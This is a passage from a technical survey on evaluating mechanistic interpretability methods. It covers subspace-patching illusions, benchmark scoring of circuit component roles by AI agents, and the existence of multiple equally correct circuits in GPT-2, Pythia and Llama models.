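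Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5 along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit instead.

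So this direction gets a full behavioural score, although its overlap with the third unit is 0. A geometric score can also mislead, since a method that returned the first and third units together would have a precision of only 1/2, even though patching both has the same effect as patching the third alone.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components can't read, so a good description of a representation may include some of those directions. If a patch of this kind changes behaviour, they would regard the change as evidence of latent causal structure.

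They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good answers. In the toy network, the readable part of the third unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the unit that carries the signal seems to fail the test.

However, this result depends on the vector's length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but rescaling removes it. The rescaled test doesn't support the other side either, because the mixture of the first two units also passes. The toy network has only one readable direction, so the test patches that direction whichever one it starts from. The MLP in GPT-2 small has up to 768 readable dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions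 there.

They next object that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the model's answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently contributes half the change needed to flip an answer is important even if it never flips one alone.

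In their reply, Wu and colleagues trained a DAS direction on each head in layer 8 separately, and every head had an IIA of 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, the two S-inhibition heads in that layer, had an IIA below 20% even when used together, although leaving either out of the full set of heads caused the largest falls in accuracy. A low IIA for one component therefore can't show that the component is irrelevant.

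The stronger evidence against the MLP direction is that patching the whole layer doesn't produce the effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which cannot encode anything the model has learned about names.

They reported similar illusions for factual recall, such as recalling the city where a landmark stands. This evidence is weaker because they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way may do no more than return the other fact's answer.

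### Using the whole component as a yardstick

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally why part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction.

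In their example, changing the input moves a two-dimensional activation by (1, 0), along the variable's own direction, and the output responds equally to both coordinates. Patching either the whole activation or only the variable's direction changes the output by 1. Patching a direction 22.5 degrees away, which has an overlap of 0.85 with the correct one, changes the output by 1.21 because it leaves out the perpendicular remainder, which contributes −0.21. A method that rewards larger effects will therefore select this direction over the correct one.

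In six small language models, DAS trained in the usual way had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though the whole activation had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

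An excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, since the residual direction for IOI also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream and passed the other checks. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting a learned subspace's effect beside the whole component's and not counting the excess alone as stronger evidence. A scoring rule could follow this advice by giving no extra credit beyond the whole component's effect.

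### Results from MIB

MIB has a separate track for methods that locate variables inside activation vectors. Mueller and colleagues tested five ways of choosing what to patch:

- The full-vector baseline replaces the entire vector.
- DAS learns a subspace for the variable.
- Another method learns a mask that selects plain neurons, meaning single dimensions of the vector.
- The same masking method selects principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.
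- It can also select features from a public sparse autoencoder.

The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The first four rows come from multiple-choice questions, where the variables are the letter of the right answer and its position in the list. The easy ARC questions are about school science. The last three rows come from RAVEL, which asks about attributes of cities.

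| Variable | Full vector | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object colours: answer letter | 77 (100) | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) |
| Object colours: answer position | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) |
| ARC: answer letter | 68 (100) | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) |
| ARC: answer position | 47 (72) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) |
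| Addition: carried digit | 35 (45) | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) |
| City: continent | 53 (62) | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) |
| City: country | 47 (53) | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) |
| City: language | 47 (57) | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) |

The full-vector baseline shows when a coarse answer gets too much credit. For the answer letter, it reaches 100% in the best layer on both sets of questions, even though it doesn't separate the letter from anything else in the vector. If the letter occupied a single direction of Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the baseline's precision would be 1/4,096.

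The whole-vector baseline does much worse on the answer's position. Some test pairs change both the position and the letters, so replacing the whole vector can carry over the other prompt's letter when only the position should change. The city questions are even stricter because half of them ask about a different attribute, which the patch must not change. Changing nothing would therefore score about 50%, and the baseline's averages are between 47% and 53%. A behavioural test can penalise a coarse answer only if some input pairs require other information in the same vector to stay the same.

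DAS has the highest average in every row, but it is the only method that learns its directions by training on the causal model's predictions. It leads plain neurons by 3 to 11 points on average, although the neurons match or slightly beat it in the best layer for the answer letter. Autoencoder features average 3 to 14 points below the neurons. The low scores for the carried digit may reflect a bad reference, since Mueller and colleagues suggest the model may have no such variable or may represent it non-linearly.

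The IOI experiment compared whole heads with DAS subspaces within heads. The best assignment of whole S-inhibition heads placed the subject's position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and its name in head 8.10. The mean squared error in predicting the logit difference was 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. Using DAS subspaces within the same four heads reduced these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. The whole-head assignment was therefore partly right, and using subspaces improved the name variable more than the position variable.

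Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team improved significantly on the original results with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that a higher score than DAS may reflect better localisation or only a larger excess. The overlap formulas can't distinguish these cases for a non-linear method, because the method may not return a linear subspace.

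### References built from subspaces

All of these tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew which subspace held each variable. They would know this for the subspace-level InterpBench models that Gupta and colleagues propose, and could use those models to test DAS and sparse autoencoders.

Two existing references come close. Models compiled with Tracr give each variable its own subspace, so testers could calculate the overlap exactly, but these models are unusually tidy. The supervised features for IOI, described in the previous section, come from an ordinary trained model, but researchers derived them from its activations rather than building them in.

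Training a model around chosen subspaces wouldn't automatically remove dormant pathways. When InterpBench's training swaps activations outside the intended circuit, it uses only values that occur on the task's inputs. Gupta and colleagues note that components outside the circuit may therefore behave differently on other inputs. If the same training used subspaces, a direction outside the reference could stay dormant throughout training, and DAS could still find a patch that activates it. The patch might have a high IIA, but its low overlap with the known subspace would show that it relies on a direction outside the reference.

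## The right component with the wrong role

A method that finds the right component can still misdescribe its role. Testers can score location and role separately or together, and their choice can change which of two methods looks better.

### Scoring location and role

Suppose a reference circuit has 10 components, and a method finds 8 of them and assigns the correct role to 5 of those. Its location recall is 8/10 = 0.8, and its role accuracy among the components it found is 5/8 = 0.625. The joint score, which counts a component only if both its location and its role are right, is 5/10 = 0.5, the product of the other two scores.

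A tester who thinks a correct location deserves some credit even with the wrong role can use

score = (c + w(f − c)) / n

where n is the number of reference components, f is the number found, c is the number found and correctly explained, and w is the credit for a wrong role. If w is 0.5, the method scores (5 + 1.5)/10 = 0.65. Setting w to 0 gives the joint score, and setting it to 1 gives location recall.

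The next table compares this method (A) with another (B) that finds only five of the components but explains all five correctly.

| Score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Location recall | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Role accuracy among those found | 0.625 | 1 |
| Joint score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half credit for a wrong role | 0.65 | 0.5 |

A scores higher with half credit, B scores higher on role accuracy, and the two tie on the joint score. A gives a researcher three more places to look, but three of its eight descriptions are false, and the researcher can't tell which.

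A method can inflate its role accuracy by returning only the components that are easiest to explain. With half credit, it can score 0.5 by returning every component in the model with a meaningless description. Testers therefore need a precision score too. If method A returned 12 components, including four outside the reference, its joint precision would be 5/12, or 0.42.

*S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that searches for components and assigns their roles at the same time. It uses only two roles. A passthrough node moves information with little change, and a functional node transforms it. The method tells them apart by measuring how much each node changes the pattern of similarities between tokens.

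The method found four of the eight heads in a published circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete acronyms, for example by predicting the "O" in "CEO", so its location recall was 0.5. It classified two of the four as expected. The other two, heads 8.11 and 10.10, can each play either a functional role (moving letters to the output) or a passthrough one (passing information along), depending on the intervention. The method labelled 8.11 as passthrough and 10.10 as functional.

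If the reference lists both heads only as letter movers, role accuracy is 0.75 and the joint score is 0.375. If it accepts either role, role accuracy is 1 and the joint score is 0.5. Zheng and colleagues prefer accepting either role and attribute the difference to the heads' multiple functions. But only two roles are available, so if either is accepted, no answer could be wrong, and these two heads provide no evidence that the method identifies roles correctly.

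Coarse roles also hide large differences. In the IOI circuit, name movers and negative name movers both count as functional, although the former promote a name and the latter suppress it.

### A benchmark with known roles

AgenticInterpBench tests only role descriptions. It gives an AI agent the location of each circuit, so location recall is 1 by design and the joint score equals role accuracy. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduced the benchmark with 84 circuits and 163 components (120 MLPs and 43 attention heads). The circuits come from InterpBench, so the researchers could trace each component to the program variable it computes. They then gave each one a short written description and one of five tags.

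| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of the current token | MLP | 15 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

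The same paper introduced an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). For each component, HyVE does the following:

1. It writes and runs code to observe the component's activations or attention.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about the component's role.
3. It designs and runs an intervention, such as an ablation, to test the hypothesis.
4. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, it proposes another, up to a limit of three.

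HyVE receives the five tags only after it has analyzed every component in the circuit. It then assigns the tags, writes the final descriptions and infers the whole circuit's task.

Tags are scored as right or wrong, and descriptions are scored 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right). In the circuit that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, HyVE correctly described the MLP as a detector of "x" and scored 2. It also correctly described the attention head as computing the running fraction, but added that the head attends mainly to the "x" positions. The head attends equally to all positions so far, so the description scored 1. In another circuit, a head counts earlier copies of a token. HyVE described this head as mostly preserving local information and scored 0.

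Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each description independently, and the benchmark used the lower score. The researchers considered it more harmful to credit a false claim about a mechanism than to under-credit an incomplete one. Using the lower score also limits the effect of a judge favouring its own output. The table shows the results for four language models running HyVE, with description scores rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

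| Model | Tag accuracy | Description score | Task accuracy | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Taking the lower of the two judges' scores lowered GPT-5.4's result the most. Its descriptions averaged 0.48 with one judge and 0.58 with the other, so averaging the two would have given 0.53 instead of 0.46. The rule didn't change the broad ranking, since both judges put GPT-5.4 third and Qwen last. They disagreed only about the order of Claude and Gemini, which were almost tied.

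Two people also rated the output of all four models on 17 components, without knowing which model had produced it. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For descriptions, kappa was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between the lower human score and the lower machine score. For task accuracy, kappa was 0.96 and 0.80. The machine scores are therefore a reasonable substitute for human ones on this benchmark, where human and machine judges both had a correct description to compare against.

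### What tag accuracy is worth

Qwen's tag accuracy is only 12 points below Claude's, but its description score is less than half of Claude's. This is partly because the tags are easy to guess. An agent that always answered "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%.

An agent can do better still if it knows whether the component is an MLP or an attention head, as HyVE does. Answering "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every head would be right 64% of the time ((72 + 32)/163). Qwen's 0.67 is three points above this, so its tags show little more than an ability to tell an MLP from a head. Claude's 0.79 is about 42% of the way from this baseline to a perfect score, and Qwen's is about 9%.

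The written descriptions are harder to guess, but their average score is ambiguous too. A score of 0.59 could mean that 59% of the descriptions were right and the rest wrong, or that 18% were right and the other 82% partly right. Someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation would want to know which, so testers should report how many descriptions received each score.

A right answer also doesn't prove that the agent found it by studying the component. The researchers compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits, running both on the same Claude model. Both identified the task with an accuracy of 0.767. But Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model being studied.

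### Adding three numbers in Llama

The researchers also tried HyVE on an ordinary trained model, using a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. They worked out the reference roles of the circuit's 10 components with their own interventions. Some components clearly mattered. For example, removing the final-position output of head 16.21, which carries the first number to the end of the prompt, reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 19%.

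Other components, such as head 15.31, were harder to describe. Removing 15.31 alone reduced accuracy only to 98%. But after the researchers had disabled head 15.3, which normally carries the third number, removing 15.31 reduced accuracy from 75% to 41%. Its role in the reference circuit is therefore to back up 15.3.

The researchers deliberately included four components that seem important but aren't needed. For example, when they converted each MLP's output directly into token predictions, the last MLP gave the strongest signal of the right answer. Removing it left accuracy at 99%.

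Three people rated each description, and the majority decided the score. The last two columns apply the strict and half-credit rules to the counts.

| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Strict score | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Gemini had the best description score on the small models but did very badly here, because it often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. One circuit isn't enough to establish a general ranking, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a high role score on built-in circuits will carry over to ordinary language models.

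### Scoring against published explanations

For most circuits in trained models, the only available reference is an explanation written by earlier researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested how well an AI system could reproduce such explanations for six published circuits. The last column below shows how many components a system would get right if it gave them all the most common role.

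| Task | Model | Components | Roles | Commonest role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

Their agent used Claude Opus 4.1 to design experiments on each component and describe its role. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions and wrote a description for each group. A judge, GPT-5, matched every description to one of the published roles. Haklay and colleagues calculated three scores:

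- Component functionality accuracy is the share of individual components whose description the judge matched to the right role.
- Cluster functionality accuracy does the same for the group descriptions.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions and measures whether the system put the same components together as the experts did, using the best one-to-one matching between the two sets of groups.

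The formula for the second score is

accuracy = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Kⱼ|) Σ 1[ŷ(c) = y(c)]

where m is the number of groups the system made, Kⱼ is one of those groups, and the inner sum runs over the components c in it. The published role of a component is y(c), and ŷ(c) is the role the judge matched to its group. The bracketed term is 1 if they agree and 0 if not.

Suppose a system makes two groups. One has four components, three of which have the role the judge chose for the group, and the other has a single component with the correct role. The score is (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875, although only 4/5 = 0.8 of the components are right. Small groups count as much as large ones, so a system can raise its score by putting high-confidence components in groups of their own. Component assignment accuracy penalises this. If a system put each of the 18 IOI heads in its own group, at most six could match the six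 expert groups, for a score of 6/18 = 0.33.

A system could get a perfect assignment score while describing every group wrongly. On Greater-Than, it could do this without running any experiments, because one expert group contains all the MLPs and the other contains all the heads.

The agent scored fairly high on all three measures but usually did not match the experts perfectly. Overall, it did no better than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote a description in one step. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Haklay and colleagues point out that these scores can't reflect the agent's main advantage, which is that it tests its hypotheses on new prompts.

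### When the reference role is doubtful

Some of the disagreements came from the published roles themselves. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), the reference for IOI in Pythia-160M, lists head 2.6 as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token before the current one. When the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern, Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

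The label could still be right, because the head could behave more regularly on IOI prompts than on ordinary text. But a system that described the head differently would lose credit even if its description covered the other 58% of cases.

They found a similar problem in the entity-tracking circuit, which answers questions such as which object is in Box C. The published analysis lists 40 heads as value fetchers, which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. On 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object at least half the time. Head 14.13 attended most strongly to it in 2% of cases. The label is therefore a poor reference for scoring individual heads, though it may fairly describe what the group does together.

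The same circuit lists head 11.23 under three roles. Like the docstring head with two functions, it needs a reference that allows more than one answer. Heads with several roles may be common. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the ten dictionary features most closely associated with each head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. A reference for one task doesn't need to list every role, but it does need to specify which prompts it covers, since an agent that tests a head on other text may correctly describe a different role.

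Researchers can also replace a published role with a better one. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover in the IOI circuit, but *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied it on ordinary web text and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence and makes the word less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which helps the model predict "war".

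To test this explanation, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They measured how much this changed the model's output distribution, compared with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

where D is the average KL divergence from the full model. The result was 76.9%. If a method now described head 10.7 as suppressing repeated words in general, a judge with only the older label might mark it as partly right, although it would be the better description.

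A head can also play the same role in two models but affect the answer differently. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, but in Pythia's they lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model answer correctly. A description of how a head affects the answer can therefore be right for one model and wrong for the other, even if the mechanism is the same.

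The Pythia reference that Haklay and colleagues used has separate roles for a negative name mover, a harmful copy suppression head and a helpful copy suppression head. McDougall and colleagues' work suggests that the first two may be the same mechanism. If they are, a system that described both heads identically would lose credit for a correct description.

Wang and colleagues say they do not understand what produces the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads, so their reference does not include an explanation. A method that explained those patterns would get no credit for it, and a strict judge might treat the extra claim as an error.

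Explanations written by experts aren't always better either. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents* compares explanations of dictionary features from human experts, an AI agent and an automated tool called Delphi, and the experts' explanations scored lowest. The comparison covers single features, and Delphi's scoring methods may favour the kind of explanation that automated systems write, but it is evidence against treating human explanations as correct by default.

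### Recalling the answer from memory

A language model's training data may include the published circuit. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit without experiments or web access. It correctly named all 16 heads in five of the role groups and described what they do, but wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit, but less accurately.

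Claude's use of prior knowledge was hard to detect from its explanations alone. It didn't mention recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms. One revealed that knowledge by calling head 9.9 a "name mover". Claude's answers were also imperfect, so a score below 1 is no evidence that a model worked without prior knowledge.

Informed guessing is a related problem. Claude said it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it proposed an algorithm similar to the published one. Only a few kinds of attention head are well known, so a model can often guess from the task which ones to expect.

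To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues scrambled the results it received. They used

(1 − α) × (original result) + α × (shuffled result)

with α between 0 and 1. Accuracy on IOI barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. Claude was therefore using the evidence, at least in part. The stable scores at lower noise levels are ambiguous, because Claude could have been relying on memory or could still have seen the pattern through the noise. The score at α = 1, where the results are fully shuffled, would be a useful baseline to report beside any role score, since it shows how well the model does without meaningful evidence.

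AgenticInterpBench reduces the risk by excluding the IOI circuits and using less familiar tasks. For the Llama case study, the researchers chose a circuit whose description appeared after the models' reported training cut-offs.

### A swap test that needs no reference

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't depend on published roles. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. They swapped the query and key weights (QK) separately from the value and output weights (OV). The distance between two heads is

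distance = ½ (√JSD(QK swap) + √JSD(OV swap))

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the swap moves the model's output distribution.

They then used these distances to calculate a silhouette score for each grouping. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

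and the score for the grouping is the average over all heads. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the head scores 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

The table gives the results for the five circuits made only of heads. The last column is Kendall's τ, which measures how well the silhouette scores and component assignment accuracy agree in ranking the system's groupings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

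| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average | Agent, best | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The expert groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is good evidence that they reflect something real in the models. But none scored above 0.21, and those for coloured objects scored almost zero. On three tasks, the agent's best grouping scored higher than the experts'. That comparison favours the agent because it uses the best of several runs, but it still shows that the expert grouping isn't always the most coherent one available.

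The correlation with expert groupings is strong for IOI in GPT-2 small but absent for the same task in Pythia. The problem could lie in Pythia's reference, which has the doubtful previous-token head and the overlapping suppression roles, or in the swap test. Two heads in different layers may do the same job but read differently encoded inputs, in which case swapping them would do damage. Two heads with little effect on the output may also seem interchangeable even if their roles are unrelated.

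Even a perfect silhouette score would not show that the descriptions are correct, because the test only measures whether the right heads are grouped together. The test is most useful for choosing between several runs of the same system when no trustworthy reference exists.

### Incomplete and incorrect descriptions

The argument for conservative scoring is that a small false claim can change the mechanism being described. For example, HyVE described one head as attending mainly to "x" tokens. After the sequence "c, x, a", the correct fraction is 1/3, which a head gets by attending equally to all three positions and averaging the "x" signal. If the head gave "x" twice as much attention as each of the others, it would get 2/4, or 1/2. The description identifies the right task but specifies a mechanism that would give the wrong answer, so someone who used it to predict or edit the model's behaviour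 would make mistakes.

An incomplete description doesn't have this problem. If HyVE's description had included only the claim that the head computes the running fraction from earlier positions, it would be true, and a researcher could build on it. Giving incomplete descriptions no credit would also hide progress, since a method that improved from wrong explanations to incomplete ones would get the same score.

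AgenticInterpBench gives both kinds of description a 1, because its middle score covers vague or incomplete answers as well as those with a false detail. Testers could separate them by splitting each role into individual claims and measuring precision and recall. If the reference role contains four claims, a description with two of them and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A description with three of them and one false claim scores 0.75 on both. The second description contains more information, but its false claim means that only the first is safe to use without further checks.

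Conservative scoring makes the most sense when researchers built the circuit and know what each component does, as in InterpBench. When the reference is a published human analysis, taking the lower of two judges' scores offers less protection, because both judges use the same reference and will make the same mistake if it is wrong. In that case, testers should treat a claim that contradicts the reference as unresolved until they have tested it on the model. For head 2.6 in Pythia, checking 150 text samples was enough to cast doubt on the published label.

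## When several different circuits are equally correct

A recovered circuit can share few units with the reference and still reproduce the model's behaviour. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the right answer, each sufficient alone, and the reference lists only one. A method that returns the other gets a precision and recall of 0, the same as a method that returns useless edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that such scores rest on the unstated assumption that a single mechanism carries out each task.

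*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compares recovered IOI circuits with the published heads using the Jaccard index. This is the number of units two circuits share divided by the number of distinct units across both. If the circuits are the same size and recall is r, the index is r/(2 − r), so a recall of 0.6 gives 0.43. EAP and its variants scored between 0.43 and 0.50. Another method, CD-T, found a circuit that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness but included none of the published heads.

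Part of that mismatch arises because the reference circuit, from Wang and colleagues, leaves out MLPs. Twelve of CD-T's fifteen top components were MLPs, which is every MLP in GPT-2 small. Only the other three could have matched, and none did.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute simple logic functions. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each of its circuits with the rest of the network removed and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning ones that made no errors.

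They then asked what each circuit computes. Working forward from the inputs, they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with each neuron's activations. On average, a perfect circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables. They scored each mapping of variables to neurons by IIA, the interchange test described earlier, and found 159 with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

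The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one interpretation either.

These counts probably overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, since two circuits can differ only by an edge that does nothing. Networks trained on several logic functions at once also had fewer explanations per function, and language models learn many tasks. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't limited to XOR.

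### Two circuits for IOI

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small using a search that learns which edges to keep, with a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit already found. On IOI, this produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name every time. They had only 96 edges in common, while two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 45. If the first circuit were the reference, the second would have a recall of 96/1,158, or 0.08.

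Circuits can differ more when they have to preserve less of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning several times on IOI. The least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when the search had to preserve only the choice between the names, and 0.34 when it had to preserve the model's whole output distribution. They think the second objective keeps edges that have little to do with the task. That may be true, but the result also means that many of the alternatives are equivalent only under the easier test of preserving the choice between the names.

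Their smallest circuit shows how easy the test can be. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Its answer is the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, and its query and key receive no signal in this circuit, so it probably attends equally to every token. The subject's name occurs twice in the prompt and the indirect object's only once, so the head would suppress the subject more and leave the right name ahead. If so, the circuit's answer depends on how often each name occurs, which is not how Wang and colleagues describe the model's method.

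### Different edges with the same function

Moving parts of one circuit into another is a better test of whether the two are interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the copying task described earlier, using words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control mixture. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

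The circuits seemed to be specialised for word frequency. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than those from different bands, and in the larger models the circuits for rare words had more edges. But the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, the Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the variation occurred within frequency bands.

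To test for real specialisation, the researchers started with a strict core of edges found in all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others. They evaluated every circuit at edge level.

| Model | Jaccard index between bands | Accuracy of strict core, as share of full circuit's | Gain on own condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) |
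|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.76 | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.56 | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.43 | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.47 | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Edges that seemed specific to one condition helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most three points. The strict core was too small to do the task well, particularly in the largest model. A larger core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits in every model above 70 million parameters. The condition-specific edges therefore seem to substitute for shared edges that the strict core lacks.

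In Pythia-1.4B, whole circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but those for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger. It did not appear in a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun. Condition-specific edges transferred well in that task too, with an efficiency of 94% to 99%.

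A test that finds no differences is informative only if it can find them when they exist. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and recall an answer memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLPs damaged only the recall, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

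ACDC and the transfer test detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had one of 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −0.06. This makes the copying result much more convincing, although real differences inside a language model may be subtler than those in this control. The test also can't detect a circuit that uses the same edges at different token positions.

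### Accepting several references

One way to score alternatives fairly is to compare the recovered circuit with every accepted reference and keep the best score:

score(C) = maxᵢ s(C, Rᵢ)

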